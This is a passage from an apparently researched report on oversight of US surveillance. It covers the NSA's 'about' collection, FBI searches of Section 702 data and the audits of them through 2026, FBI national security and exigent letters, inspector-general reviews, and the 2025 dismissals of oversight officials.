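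According to Collyer's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2017) for the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, the government did not mention the two reviews at her October 4, 2016 hearing on the renewal and recent compliance problems. It told the court about them on October 24, two days before her deadline to rule. At a second hearing on October 26, she attributed this omission to an institutional "lack of candor" at the NSA and called the matter "a very serious Fourth Amendment issue".

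Collyer put off her decision until the government could explain how far the problem went. In January 2017 the NSA still couldn't list every system that analysts might have used for the forbidden searches, and its reviews had left out systems that weren't connected to its auditing software. The government asked for time until May 26, but Collyer gave it until April 28.

Other safeguards from 2011 had gone wrong. Between April 2015 and January 2016, an error may have caused the NSA to file some of the riskiest bundles with the ordinary ones. The agency had never trained any analysts to work with the segregated bundles. It had mislabeled some upstream messages as coming from service providers, so analysts had probably been able to search them for Americans. The NSA took eleven months to send the court even a preliminary notice of this error.

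On March 30, 2017, the government offered to end "about" collection. The NSA would collect only messages to or from a target, and it would destroy the raw upstream internet data it had gathered up to March 17, though it could keep intelligence reports and certain other records based on that data. Collyer approved the new rules on April 26. Two days later, the NSA (2017) said in a posted statement that when incidents occur, "we immediately report them to oversight bodies", although Collyer had just written that the government too often failed to report violations promptly.

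The 2017 change was a real reversal, since the NSA gave up both the practice and most of the data it had produced. But at the government's request, Collyer also lifted the ban on searching upstream data for Americans. She reasoned that the most troubling messages would no longer be there, which was a fair but limited argument. This was the second time a judge had approved wider searching for Americans in a decision that dealt with a problem in the collection.

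### What the court could and couldn't do

The court learned about the bundles roughly two years and eight months after it first approved the program, and the NSA took almost six more years to stop. Nearly five years after Bates approved the search ban, the government admitted that analysts were breaking the ban much more often than it had previously told the court.

The court had leverage because its judges could refuse the annual certification if the rules were failing in practice, even if the written rules were sound. Bates got his sample through this leverage. He could also cite a federal law that makes it a crime to knowingly use information from unauthorized surveillance. Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Udall also asked for a count of domestic messages in April and July 2011, according to the national-security blog emptywheel, but they had no power to refuse the certification.

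This leverage was limited because the old certifications stayed in force while a judge deliberated. The NSA kept collecting throughout the more than five months Bates spent on his case and for most of the seven months Collyer spent on hers. Neither judge ordered an end to "about" collection. The government seems to have given it up because the NSA couldn't reliably follow the conditions attached to it.

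The court had no way to find facts for itself. Bates relied on a government letter and then on a sample that the NSA had drawn and read. Collyer relied on the inspector general and the compliance office, which could examine the searches directly, and on the government's willingness to pass on what they found.

Six senators urged Collyer to appoint a technical adviser or hire a full-time technical expert, and emptywheel complained that she apparently hadn't considered appointing even a legal amicus in the 2017 review. A good engineer might well have asked in 2008 exactly what the equipment captured, and so discovered the bundles three years sooner. But an adviser who saw only what the government filed would have had little chance of learning how often analysts broke the search ban.

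### The law on resuming "about" collection

Collyer wrote that she wasn't questioning whether "about" collection was proper under the safeguards approved in 2011, so the NSA could have asked to resume it. Congress made this harder in January 2018, when it renewed Section 702 through the FISA Amendments Reauthorization Act of 2017. The act banned the deliberate collection of "about" messages unless the government first obtained the court's approval and gave the intelligence and judiciary committees 30 days' written notice, with an exception for emergencies. If Congress did nothing during those 30 days, the NSA could restart the collection.

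In April 2024 Congress repealed this exception in the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act, which also widened the definition of a service provider. After that, the government needed a new act of Congress to resume "about" collection.

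## FBI searches of Section 702 data, 2016 to 2026

The FBI receives part of what the government collects under Section 702 and uses it in investigations inside the United States. Without a warrant, an agent can search this data for an American's name, phone number or email address and read the results. The bureau gets data only on targets relevant to an open national security investigation, about 3.7 percent of all targets in 2024, but most or all of its field offices have staff who can search it.

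A search has to meet three conditions. The agent must be looking for foreign intelligence, must have specific facts suggesting that the search will find some, and must word the search so that it doesn't bring in much else. An agent who runs a list of names through the database just in case breaks the second condition. If agents do this often enough, the program's mission expands from watching foreigners abroad, which Congress approved, to running background checks on Americans, even if each agent thinks of the searches as a routine precaution.

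### Auditors find the problem

According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025), the Justice Department's National Security Division found no significant problems when it audited the FBI's searches in the program's first years, but it saw violations rise from about 2016. It attributed many of them to "fundamental misunderstandings" of the rules. Some agents were checking groups of people for damaging information without asking whether there was a reason to search for each person. They often used a batch tool that ran many names at once under a single justification, so one bad decision could produce many violations.

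Routine auditing uncovered the violations without a leak or a lawsuit. The division reported them to the FISA Court, which found in October 2018 that the FBI had made so many unjustified searches that its rules, as applied, violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment. The court also found that the bureau and its auditors disagreed on what the rules meant. Analysts at the CIA, the NSA and the National Counterterrorism Center had to write down why a search for an American was likely to find foreign intelligence, but FBI agents didn't, which made their searches harder to audit. The opinion did not become public until a year later. The copy in The Intercept's *2018 FISC Ruling Shows How FBI Abused NSA Mass Surveillance Powers* bears a release date of October 8, 2019.

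In 2019 the FBI changed its software so that agents had to give a reason before they could read the results of a search for an American, but they could pick the reason from a menu of stock answers. The violations continued in 2020 and 2021. Agents had too little reason for searches they ran on people arrested during the protests of summer 2020, suspects in the January 6 attack on the Capitol, more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, and members of Congress.

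Some agents broke the rules without knowing that they were searching Section 702 data. The FBI's systems included it in every search unless the agent opted out, because the designers didn't want anyone to miss a threat. Judge Collyer had criticized the same flaw in the NSA's tools in 2017, but the FBI didn't fix its systems until mid-2021.

In September 2021 the FISA Court called the problems "substantial and persistent", and the FBI's reading of its rules "unreasonably lenient". It also discussed searches made only to find evidence of a crime. Since 2018 the FBI had needed a court order to read the results of some of these searches, but it had never applied for one, and the Justice Department had reported several violations. The department claimed that the FBI had made no such searches for Americans in a three-month period. The court said this "strains credulity", the same words Judge Walton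 had used about the NSA's excuses in 2009.

But the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court didn't stop the searches. As with the NSA, agents kept searching while the government worked on each new version of the rules. In April 2022, three and a half years after it first found the FBI's practice unconstitutional, the court reviewed the FBI's failures again and approved its rules. It found that they met the statute "as written and as likely to be implemented".

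### Fewer searches

The more effective changes came in 2021 and 2022, after orders from the court and from the Justice Department's leaders. The FBI excluded Section 702 data from searches unless the agent asked for it, required a lawyer's approval for batches of 100 or more searches, and made agents explain in their own words each search for an American. From March 2022, agents needed the deputy director's approval to search for politicians or journalists. The number of searches then fell sharply.

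| Twelve months ending in November | FBI searches for Americans |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 |
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

Batch searches in a single investigation of foreign hackers account for most of the jump in 2021, but the 2022 figure is also 86 percent lower than the 2020 figure. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General dates the main drop to late 2021, after the change of default and the new rule on batches. Nobody has formally studied the cause, but the timing suggests that changing the software reduced searches much more than training had.

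In April 2024 Congress wrote many of these rules into the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act (RISAA) and added some of its own. A supervisor or lawyer must now approve every search for an American unless someone's life or safety is at risk. So far the FBI has let only lawyers give this approval. Political appointees may not help approve batch or sensitive searches. If the FBI searches for a member of Congress, it must promptly tell that member and the congressional leadership unless this would impede an investigation.

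RISAA also banned searches made only to find evidence of a crime, except to address threats of death or serious injury or to meet duties in litigation. Most of the law's other rules on searches concern paperwork and approval, but this one removed a purpose for which the FBI had been allowed to search. This ban and the end of mass checks on people under no particular suspicion make the case a partial reversal, which came about eight years after auditors first noticed the rise in violations.

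### What the amici changed

In 2018, amici proposed that FBI agents record a reason for a search before reading the results. The FISA Court liked the idea because it would help auditors and make agents stop to think about the rules. The FBI adopted a weak version in 2019, which had agents choose a reason from a menu. In 2024, Congress passed a law requiring agents to justify their searches with a written statement of facts.

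An amicus also influenced a new use of the data. RISAA expanded the use of Section 702 to vet foreigners seeking to enter the United States, and an amicus warned the court that these checks could reveal the names of Americans who had been in touch with an applicant. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, the resulting rules generally let the NSA pass on information about an American only if it is necessary to protect against terrorism or drug trafficking. The NSA must also reasonably believe that it contains "significant foreign intelligence information". The court upheld the NSA's revised vetting procedures in September 2024, according to ODNI.

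A Volokh Conspiracy post warns that these limits may go too far, for example if intelligence files tie a would-be visitor to an American drug smuggler. That may be right in some cases, but the amicus limited the side effects of a new purpose before they became routine, which rarely happened in the phone-records or "about" disputes.

The FISA Court was similarly careful with the new certification on the drug trade. Information about a foreigner counts as foreign intelligence if it relates to protecting the country, but information about an American must be necessary for that. The government's rules for searching the drug data didn't state this difference expressly. According to the court's *2025 Section 702 Certification ABC Memorandum Opinion* (2025), the judge found that this and related gaps made the rules unreasonable under the Fourth Amendment. Agencies could now target fairly minor figures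 in the drug trade, so they were likely to collect much more information about Americans that had no intelligence use.

Both disputes concerned rules that the government had to submit to the court, so the judges and amici could read the text and see what it left out.

### The inspector general's review

RISAA required the Justice Department's inspector general to check whether the FBI was following the new rules. The inspector general published the review in October 2025. It covered RISAA's first year in effect, from April 20, 2024 to April 20, 2025. The investigators interviewed 26 people and examined audits, court filings and approval forms. They relied on the National Security Division's decisions about which searches had broken the rules, rather than judging individual searches themselves.

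The division had reviewed about 9,089 searches that the FBI had labeled as searches for Americans, and found 127 violations, for a compliance rate of 98.6 percent. (This total includes repeated searches, which the yearly figures above leave out.) The violations were mostly minor:

- 68 searches failed one of the three basic conditions. Of these, 37 contained typing errors, 13 were broader than they should have been because the agent hadn't limited them properly, and 18 lacked enough facts to justify them.
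- 49 had no lawyer's approval, and almost half of these took place in the first two months of the new rule.
- 3 had an inadequate written explanation.
- 7 concerned the news media and lacked the deputy director's approval.

This is much better than in 2021, and the inspector general concluded that the FBI no longer seemed to be making improper searches on a large scale. But he would not say that its problems were "entirely in the past", because one good year didn't outweigh such a poor record.

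The rate also depends on how agents label their searches. The division examined 10,667 searches that agents in 19 FBI offices had labeled as not being about Americans, and found that 64 were. Agents ran 57 of those without a lawyer's approval. None of the 64 counted toward the 98.6 percent. The division doesn't review every search with this label, so there are probably more mislabeled searches.

RISAA had the Justice Department audit every labeled search for an American, but only until April 20, 2026, or until the Attorney General certified that the FBI had its own process for doing so. The inspector general wanted the department's lawyers to keep reviewing every search, partly because of problems in the FBI's internal audit office. The office's national security unit had three full-time employees and three contractors, with more than a dozen jobs unfilled. In 2025 the FBI abolished the post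 of the official who led the audit office and moved the office into another division.

FBI Director Kash Patel, however, told Congress that the bureau now has a "continuous double audit" and that, according to the FISA Court, its searches are "over 99 percent compliant" (Homeland Security News Wire, *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*). Two sets of auditors are better than one, but both can check only the searches that the FBI's systems record.

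### Searches that nobody counted

Suppose an agent searches for a foreign arms dealer and gets 5,000 messages. A menu beside the results lists everyone who sent or received them, including a woman in Ohio. The agent selects her name and sees only her messages with the dealer. The FBI did not require a written reason or a lawyer's approval for this, and the department did not audit it, as they would have if the agent had typed her name into the search box.

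The FBI had a tool much like this, called the Advanced Filter Function. Users could select a case file or a "facility" (roughly, an account or phone number) and review the messages of people in contact with foreign targets, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026). The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026) reports that Justice Department officials learned about the tool in August 2024, four months after RISAA became law. They later decided that using it amounted to making new searches. The department told the FISA Court in February 2025, according to Mediafax's *Guvernul SUA ține secretă o hotărâre*, a Romanian article relaying reporting by Wired. The FBI switched the tool off the next month and later brought it back with changes the department had approved.

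The original view that filtering isn't searching has a reasonable basis. The agent had already made a proper search and could have read all 5,000 messages, so the filter only saved time. But the rules on searching for Americans exist to stop agents from singling people out without a good reason, and a filter makes that easy. Without one, few agents would read thousands of messages just out of curiosity about the woman in Ohio.

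The Brennan Center, a legal institute that favors requiring a warrant, argues that these searches make the official figures unreliable. The FBI didn't count them, get approval for them or record the reasons, so they appear in neither the yearly totals nor the compliance rate. The effect could be large, because a search without the required approval is a violation. If agents had used the filter on Americans 1,000 times during the inspector general's year, the division would have had 1,127 violations in 10,089 searches, and the compliance rate would have been about 89 percent. The real number might be far smaller or larger, and the Brennan Center thinks nobody will ever know it.

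The inspector general reported the tool and noted that it had led to an unspecified number of violations. He also acknowledged that later court rulings could change which actions count as violations. His 98.6 percent figure is therefore a fair measure of how agents behaved when the system recorded their actions, but it can't measure what they did with the tool, which left no such record.

### The secret opinion of March 2026

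On March 17, 2026, the FISA Court approved another year of Section 702 collection and again criticized the agencies' filters. The opinion is secret, so the public knows about it only through journalists and senators. The New York Times revealed the ruling on April 9, according to The American Prospect (2026). The Times reported that the judge had objected to tools that agencies built to help analysts process messages.

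International Business Times UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* draws on reports by the Times and Wired to describe the ruling in more detail. The court reportedly held that filtering results to one American's messages counts as a search for that person. Analysts had been filtering results this way without the approvals, written reasons and records that the law requires. The court ordered the agencies to rebuild the filters. The Times later reported that the Justice Department was appealing, but no outcome is public.

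Accounts of the current tools conflict. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, the privacy board's staff reported in April 2026 that the FBI now records and restricts each selection made with the filter as if it were a separate search. The Brennan Center, relying on press reports, says the FBI used a similar tool without following the rules, apparently with the Justice Department's approval, and that the NSA and CIA had such tools too. The two accounts may describe different tools, or the same tool at different times. Only the opinion could settle this, and it would probably also show who first told the judge about the problem.

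The law gave the government 180 days, until September 13, to declassify the opinion or publish a summary of its legal conclusions. ODNI (2025) had released the previous year's opinion two days before the equivalent deadline. The leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee, Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Mark Warner, asked for the new opinion to be published by May 15. Todd Blanche, then the acting attorney general, told the Senate Judiciary Committee in July that he expected to release it before the September deadline. The government published neither the opinion nor a summary by either date.

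On October 26, Senators Ron Wyden and Adam Schiff wrote to Blanche and to the new Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. They said the opinion documented "serious abuses" and demanded its release, along with the names of the officials responsible for the delay, by November 6. The opinion was still secret in mid-November, according to *Himes, GOP Senators Push To Slip FISA Spy Powers Into NDAA* (Macon, 2026).

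Eight days after the ruling, the government released a fact sheet that put the FBI's compliance rate at 98.9 percent. Wired examined seven official fact sheets from that month and found that none mentioned the court's criticism. Congress was then debating whether to renew Section 702, but the public could not yet read the ruling, which helped explain what the compliance rate left out.

### Whether agents now search too little

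Several FBI and Justice Department witnesses told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that they were very concerned about the drop in searches, because agents might be missing threats. They blamed long approval forms, repeated questions from auditors, and fear of punishment. Some had heard colleagues call the penalties "FISA jail". Many searches also find nothing, so agents may decide that searching isn't worth the effort.

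The witnesses had little direct evidence that agents had become reluctant to run searches. None of the people who ran them said they were reluctant themselves, and the inspector general didn't investigate the cause of the decline. The drop from hundreds of thousands of searches to a few thousand is also hard to interpret as lost intelligence, because the earlier totals included searches that agents didn't know they were making and large batches run without a proper reason.

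The privacy board's staff took up the same question in their April 2026 report, written after President Trump had fired the board's Democratic members. The staff found that searches for Americans had helped thwart several threats to life and infrastructure, according to The Volokh Conspiracy. They thought the reforms were deterring unnecessary searches, but feared that agents might also be avoiding proper ones. This is plausible, since a rule that slows every search will discourage some proper ones. To find out how many, someone would have to check past investigations for searches that agents skipped and that would have helped.

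The number of searches fell from about 57,000 in 2023 to 7,400 in 2025, but it rose by about a third in the last year of that period. The Volokh Conspiracy, which gives those two figures, describes the number as still falling. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, obtained the FBI's letter to Congress with the new figure and noted that the letter included no reason for the increase. A single rise doesn't prove that agents have overcome their reluctance, but it suggests that the rules aren't steadily reducing searches, unless agents have simply moved some of them to or from the filters.

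### The law lapses

The main reform critics want is a warrant requirement. In December 2024 a federal judge in New York, LaShann DeArcy Hall, ruled that warrantless searches of Section 702 data had violated the Fourth Amendment in the case of Agron Hasbajrami, whom the FBI had arrested in 2011. He had pleaded guilty to a terrorism charge before the government told him that some of its evidence came from Section 702. An appeals court had held in 2019 that such searches need their own constitutional test, as Common Dreams' *Boosting Reform Calls, Judge Finds FISA Section 702 Backdoor Searches Unconstitutional* recounts. By contrast, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court in March 2025 again judged the searches as part of the whole program, so the government didn't have to justify each one separately.

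Supporters of the program think the existing oversight is enough. Representative Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, has called it the country's "most rigorously overseen" surveillance program and said he has seen "zero evidence of abuse", according to Mother Jones' *Top intelligence Democrat says GOP should renew spy program* (2026). Adam Klein, the former chairman of the privacy board, and Senator John Cornyn also pressed for renewal in a Wall Street Journal article in November 2026. Himes is right that few programs receive as much oversight, but his claim about abuse is hard to assess while the latest court opinion remains secret.

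Section 702 lapsed on June 12, 2026, after Congress failed to agree on a renewal. The House had rejected a short extension the day before by 218 votes to 198, with Democrats objecting to Trump's choice of acting intelligence director. Collection continued because the law lets the court's yearly approval run its full term. Companies that refuse to hand over messages still risk fines of $250,000 a day, according to KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026). Clayton testified in November that the lapse had caused no substantial drop in collection, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. The expiry date had almost no practical effect for months, although it is supposed to be Congress's strongest check on the program.

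Clayton, Blanche and the CIA's director asked Congress in November to restore the law before Democrats took control of both chambers in January. Himes urged Republicans to do the same, and warned that a renewal under the new Congress would be "very different". Wyden said he had never felt so close to real reform. The two sides also argued over whether to attach the renewal to the annual defense bill, which opponents said would prevent a separate vote on warrants. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), dated December 4, reports that the dispute over the defense bill was still unsettled on November 18 and that the law had not been restored. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the court's approval runs out on March 17, 2027.

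## Inspectors general and the FBI's national security letters

In 2025 the Justice Department's inspector general relied on government lawyers to identify FBI searches that had broken the rules. In 2006 an earlier inspector general, Glenn Fine, checked the bureau's use of national security letters by sending investigators to read case files at four FBI field offices. In 77 files they found almost as many violations as the FBI had reported nationwide in three years.

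A national security letter is a demand for customer records that the FBI sends straight to a company, without asking a judge. The FBI can demand lists of calls from phone companies, email addresses and billing details from internet providers, and account records from banks. The law also treats casinos, pawnbrokers and travel agencies as financial institutions, so the FBI can demand their records too. It can't use the letters to get the content of calls or emails. Nearly every letter forbids the company to tell anyone about it, so the customer has no chance to object.

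### A lower standard

The oldest of these powers date from 1986, when Congress made exceptions to its privacy laws for investigations of foreign spies. DOJ OIG's *Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Use of National Security Letters* (2007) describes how the Patriot Act loosened the limits on them in October 2001. Until then, the records requested had to concern a foreign power or one of its agents, and only a few senior officials at headquarters could sign a letter. Afterward, the records only had to be relevant to an investigation of terrorism or espionage, and the heads of all 56 field offices could sign.

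If agents suspected a graduate student of spying for a foreign government, they could demand his phone records under the old rule. The new rule also allowed them to demand the records of the landlord he called, and perhaps of the people the landlord called, without suspecting any of them. Agents had no clear guidance on whether to go that far.

That review and its follow-up, DOJ OIG's *A Review of the FBI's Use of National Security Letters* (2008), show that use of the letters grew quickly. The figures count requests because one letter can contain many. The last column covers only requests for which the FBI recorded whether it was investigating an American.

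| Year | Requests | Share from investigations of Americans |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | about 8,500 | not available |
| 2003 | about 39,000 | 39% |
| 2004 | about 56,000 | 51% |
| 2005 | about 47,000 | 53% |
| 2006 | 49,425 | 57% |

The spike in 2004 came from nine letters in one investigation, which covered 11,100 phone numbers. The true totals are higher, because the case files Fine's investigators read contained 22 percent more requests than the FBI's tracking database showed for the same letters. Delays in entering data also kept almost 4,600 requests out of the FBI's reports to Congress.

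Congress had openly voted for the lower standard but couldn't track how the FBI used it. The FBI's database didn't record whether a request concerned a suspect or someone else, and the FBI couldn't estimate how many of the people it had asked about were not under investigation. It kept the records indefinitely, even if the investigation came to nothing, and copied them into a system that nearly 12,000 people could search.

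### Seventy-seven case files

When Congress renewed the Patriot Act in March 2006, it ordered the inspector general to review the FBI's national security letters, including "any improper or illegal use" of them, and to report within a year. His investigators interviewed more than 100 FBI employees and examined over 31,000 documents. They chose 77 case files in New York, Chicago, Philadelphia and San Francisco and checked 293 letters against the law, the Attorney General's guidelines and the FBI's own policies.

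Until then, oversight had depended on FBI employees reporting themselves. Anyone who noticed a possible violation was supposed to tell the bureau's lawyers within 14 days, and the lawyers decided whether to inform the president's Intelligence Oversight Board. For 2003 through 2005, the entire FBI produced 26 reports. The investigators found 22 unreported possible violations in 17 of the 77 files they examined.

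The FBI had issued about 44,000 letters in terrorism and espionage cases during those years. The investigators found 22 violations in 293 letters, a rate of 7.5 percent, which would mean around 3,300 violations if it held for all the letters. This is only a rough guide because the sample wasn't random, but the FBI's own later check of a larger, random sample found a higher rate, 9.4 percent. Even that was probably too low, because Fine's investigators reread files from three offices that FBI inspectors had passed as clean and found 15 more violations.

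The investigators found no deliberate lawbreaking in the 22 cases, and in many of them the FBI could have obtained the same records properly. Companies caused ten of the cases, for example by sending records for the wrong phone number or for too long a period. A few cases were more serious. The FBI used two letters to demand full credit reports in a spying case, although the law allowed this only in terrorism cases. In another case, which the investigators learned about from the press, the FBI tried to use a letter to get a student's housing and health records from a university in North Carolina. The university refused, and agents had to come back with a grand jury subpoena.

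Lawyers in each FBI field office were supposed to catch such mistakes before a letter went out. But they worked for the head of the office, whose deputies had usually approved the underlying investigation by the time a request reached the lawyers. When one of these lawyers asked 22 colleagues whether they would approve a particular request, some said they would for reasons unrelated to its merits. This helps explain why 60 percent of the files contained at least one violation of the FBI's internal rules on approving letters.

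### Emergencies that weren't

The worst abuses happened at FBI headquarters, where the Communications Analysis Unit often obtained phone records without national security letters. Fine (2010), in *Statement of Glenn A. Fine, Inspector General, U.S. Department of Justice*, traced the practice to the weeks after September 11, 2001, when a phone company's fraud analyst worked in the FBI's New York office to help trace the hijackers' calls. Agents at first gave him grand jury subpoenas, but later gave him letters promising that subpoenas would follow. Some of these FBI employees moved to headquarters in 2003 to help set up the unit and brought the practice with them. Three phone companies placed employees with access to company databases in the unit's office.

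In its "exigent letters", the unit asked for phone records, citing an emergency, and stated that the FBI had already sent the necessary subpoenas to prosecutors. In most cases it hadn't, and many of the letters involved no emergency. Investigators couldn't confirm a single subpoena for the first 25 letters they examined from a random sample of 88. Between March 2003 and November 2006, the unit issued at least 722 of these letters, covering more than 2,000 phone numbers. No supervisor or lawyer had to review them, and phone company employees sometimes wrote them for the FBI to sign.

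FBI staff often asked for records without a letter. They requested records on at least 3,500 phone numbers by email, by phone, in person or on Post-it notes. They also took what they called "sneak peeks", in which a phone company employee summarized a person's calls or turned the screen around to show them the records. One senior official compared the arrangement to "having the ATM in your living room".

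Much of this was ordinary rule-breaking for counterterrorism, but some of it was mission expansion. Employees of a unit meant to analyze terrorists' calls also took sneak peeks to look for fugitives and the sources of press leaks. The FBI sought reporters' phone records without the Attorney General's approval in three leak investigations and obtained them in two. One set of records stayed in an FBI database for more than three years, until Fine's investigators found that the bureau had obtained it improperly.

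FBI lawyers outside the unit had learned of the exigent letters by late 2004, and at least one thought the practice was illegal. For nearly two years they advised the unit to save the letters for real emergencies and to send proper national security letters afterward, but they didn't stop the practice, and in 2006 they approved a reworded version. Some senior officials later claimed not to have known. DOJ OIG's *Review of the FBI Use of Exigent Letters and Other Requests* (2010) quotes one of them, Willie Hulon, who had run the counterterrorism division, as having "assumed that we were using the NSL legal process".

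The practice continued after the inspector general began asking about it in 2006. The counterterrorism division responded with three "blanket" national security letters, meant to cover records it already had, and the FBI later issued eight more. The law doesn't allow retroactive letters, and the FBI didn't disclose in any of the eleven that it already had the records.

### What ended and what didn't

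The inspector general published his findings on March 9, 2007. In a statement the same day, *Response to DOJ Inspector General's Report* (2007), the FBI defended national security letters as "indispensable" and welcomed his agreement on their value. The FBI then banned exigent letters, trained its staff in the rules, and eventually moved the phone companies' employees out of its offices.

The FBI reversed its use of exigent letters about four years after the headquarters unit began sending them. Fine had no authority to order this. The FBI's lawyers had known about the practice for more than two years, and his investigators had been asking about it for months, so publication probably prompted the change. The deadline from Congress also helped, because it meant the FBI couldn't wait out the review.

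The follow-up in March 2008 found that the FBI had made significant progress, with a new compliance office, a better tracking system and outside checks by the National Security Division, but that it was "too early" to tell whether these would eliminate the problems. There was also a plan to limit how long the FBI kept the records, but Fine's office considered it inadequate and the Justice Department withdrew it. *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Use of Exigent Letters* (2010), DOJ OIG's full account of those letters, blamed every level of the bureau. Fine published all three reports without losing his job, which inspectors general could no longer count on after the dismissals of 2025.

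The FBI reviewed the records case by case, deleted those for nearly 20 percent of the phone numbers in the exigent and blanket letters, and kept the rest. Fine considered the process reasonable under the circumstances. In *FBI's use of Exigent Letters*, Caproni (2010), the FBI's general counsel, told a House subcommittee that about half of the disclosures either weren't forbidden by law or were tied to clear emergencies. Even if she was right, about half had neither justification.

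After reading a draft of the 2010 report, the FBI also offered a new legal defense, that it could have obtained some of the records without a letter, a subpoena or an emergency if the companies gave them up voluntarily. It had never relied on this theory while collecting the records. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions bind the executive branch, agreed in a secret opinion on January 8, 2010. emptywheel's *Feingold, Durbin, and Wyden Demand the OLC Opinon on Exigent Letters* (2010) reproduces a letter in which three senators demanded a copy. Truthout's *Obama assertion* reports that the newspaper chain McClatchy requested one under open-records law. In 2014 a federal appeals court ruled that the department could keep the opinion from the public.

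The FBI told Fine that it didn't intend to use the full scope of this authority. He still warned Congress about the theory, because it included none of the safeguards that Congress had attached to national security letters. His investigation ended an illegal practice, but it also prompted the government to claim that part of the practice was legal.

The FBI continued to issue national security letters without a judge's approval and under the relevance standard. None of Fine's 2007 recommendations would have changed either condition. Fine's job as inspector general was to measure the FBI's conduct against existing law, so his criticism mostly didn't cover the largest expansion of the power, which Congress had approved in 2001.

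### Stellar Wind

Fine's office also helped review Stellar Wind, the program that President Bush secretly authorized in October 2001 and that included the NSA's bulk collection of phone records. Few people were allowed to know about it. The NSA's own inspector general didn't learn of it until August 2002, and Congress didn't order a full review until July 2008.

The resulting *Unclassified Report on the Presidents Surveillance Program 2009* (2009), by five Offices of Inspectors General, covered the Justice and Defense Departments, the CIA, the NSA and the office that coordinates the intelligence agencies. A joint review made sense because no single inspector general could follow the program across all five. The CIA, for example, used the program's intelligence and drafted the early threat assessments that supported its renewal, according to the report.

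The inspectors had much less cooperation from the people who had made the decisions. They interviewed more than 200 people, but Democracy Now!'s *Gov't Report* (2009) lists four who refused: former Attorney General John Ashcroft, former CIA Director George Tenet, the Justice Department lawyer John Yoo, and Vice President Cheney's aide David Addington. The NSA's inspector general asked the White House for its records of meetings about the program but had received no reply by the time he finished his part of the review, according to the copy held by The Black Vault, an archive of declassified documents.

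The inspectors concluded that the program had received too little legal review at the start and that its value was unclear, according to a New York Times article quoted in *IGs' Report on President Bush's Warrantless Surveillance Program* (2009), from Nancy Pelosi's office. These criticisms were serious but came too late to affect the main decision. A year earlier, the law that ordered the review had also created Section 702, which gave much of the surveillance a basis in statute.

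The public got only a short version in 2009. DOJ OIG released a fuller but still partly censored version after the New York Times sued for it.

### Errors the FISA Court couldn't see

Inspectors general don't always need an order from Congress to open a review. The Justice Department's inspector general began reviewing the Carter Page wiretaps in 2018, though no law required it, and found 17 significant errors and omissions in the four applications.

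Earlier, for the 2010 report on exigent letters, Fine's investigators had checked 37 applications to the FISA Court and found five false statements in four sworn declarations. FBI personnel had told the judges that phone records came from national security letters when they had come from exigent letters or spoken requests. The Justice Department considered the errors immaterial but notified the court.

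After the Page report, the inspector general checked whether the problem went beyond one politically charged case. Since 2001, the FBI's Woods procedures had required agents to keep a file with a document supporting each factual claim in an application. His auditors picked 29 other applications from eight field offices and asked for the files. The FBI couldn't find four of the files. In each of the other 25 applications, the auditors found claims that the file contradicted or didn't support.

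A poor file doesn't prove that a wiretap was unjustified. The Justice Department later reviewed the 29 applications and told the court it had found 209 errors, of which it considered only four material. Its figure deserves some caution because the department was judging its own work, though many of the errors were small, such as a wrong date. The audit did establish that a safeguard the court had relied on for almost two decades often didn't work, and that nobody could have learned this by reading applications.

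The FISA Court could order the government to make changes, which the inspector general could not, and it acted on his findings. Eight days after receiving the Page report, it ordered the government to explain how it would make future applications accurate, and on March 5, 2020, it ordered further measures. Both orders are in the Federation of American Scientists' archive.

### Buying phone locations

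The Homeland Security inspector general examined, without a court's backing, how Customs and Border Protection (CBP), Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and the Secret Service bought access to phone-location data. Many ordinary phone apps record where their users go, and data brokers sell that information. An agency that wanted similar records from a phone company would generally need a warrant. FedScoop's *ICE pursuing privacy approvals related to controversial phone location data* reports that the inspector general found nine contracts for two databases in fiscal years 2019 and 2020.

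A 2002 law requires agencies to assess the privacy effects of technology such as smartphone location tracking before they buy it, but ICE, CBP and the Secret Service went ahead without an approved assessment. EPIC's *DHS OIG* (2023) reports that the inspector general blamed weak internal controls and a departmental privacy office that "did not follow or enforce its own privacy policies". One CBP official had used the data to track coworkers (Cox, 2023, *ICE, CBP, Secret Service All Illegally Used Smartphone Location Data*).

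In September 2023 the inspector general recommended that ICE stop using the data until it obtained approved assessments. ICE at first refused, saying the data was important to its work, but later began seeking the approvals. It also announced a pause in its use of commercial data, but the researcher Jack Poulson claimed ICE was getting around the pause through an existing contract. His evidence was an irregularity in the contracting records, which is suggestive but doesn't show what ICE did with the data (Poulson's *ICE seemingly inflated its contract*). The official entry for *CBP, ICE, and Secret Service Did Not Adhere to Privacy Policies* lists the recommendation to stop as "Open", meaning ICE hadn't satisfied it.

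The pause didn't last. In 2025 ICE bought software from Penlink that includes Webloc, a tool for tracking phones through commercial location data. The inspector general's advice wouldn't necessarily have prevented this, since he had asked ICE to stop only until the paperwork was in order, and he couldn't have enforced a stricter demand. Members of Congress have since asked him to investigate the purchases again.

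## The removal of privacy board members and inspectors general

The inspector general who advised ICE to stop using phone-location data couldn't make it comply, but he kept his job. Within days of returning to office in January 2025, President Trump dismissed about seventeen other inspectors general and the three Democrats on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, leaving the board with one member, Beth Williams, a Republican. The dismissals became public almost at once, without an audit or a leak, but nearly two years later the courts had not restored the board.

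### A board inside the White House

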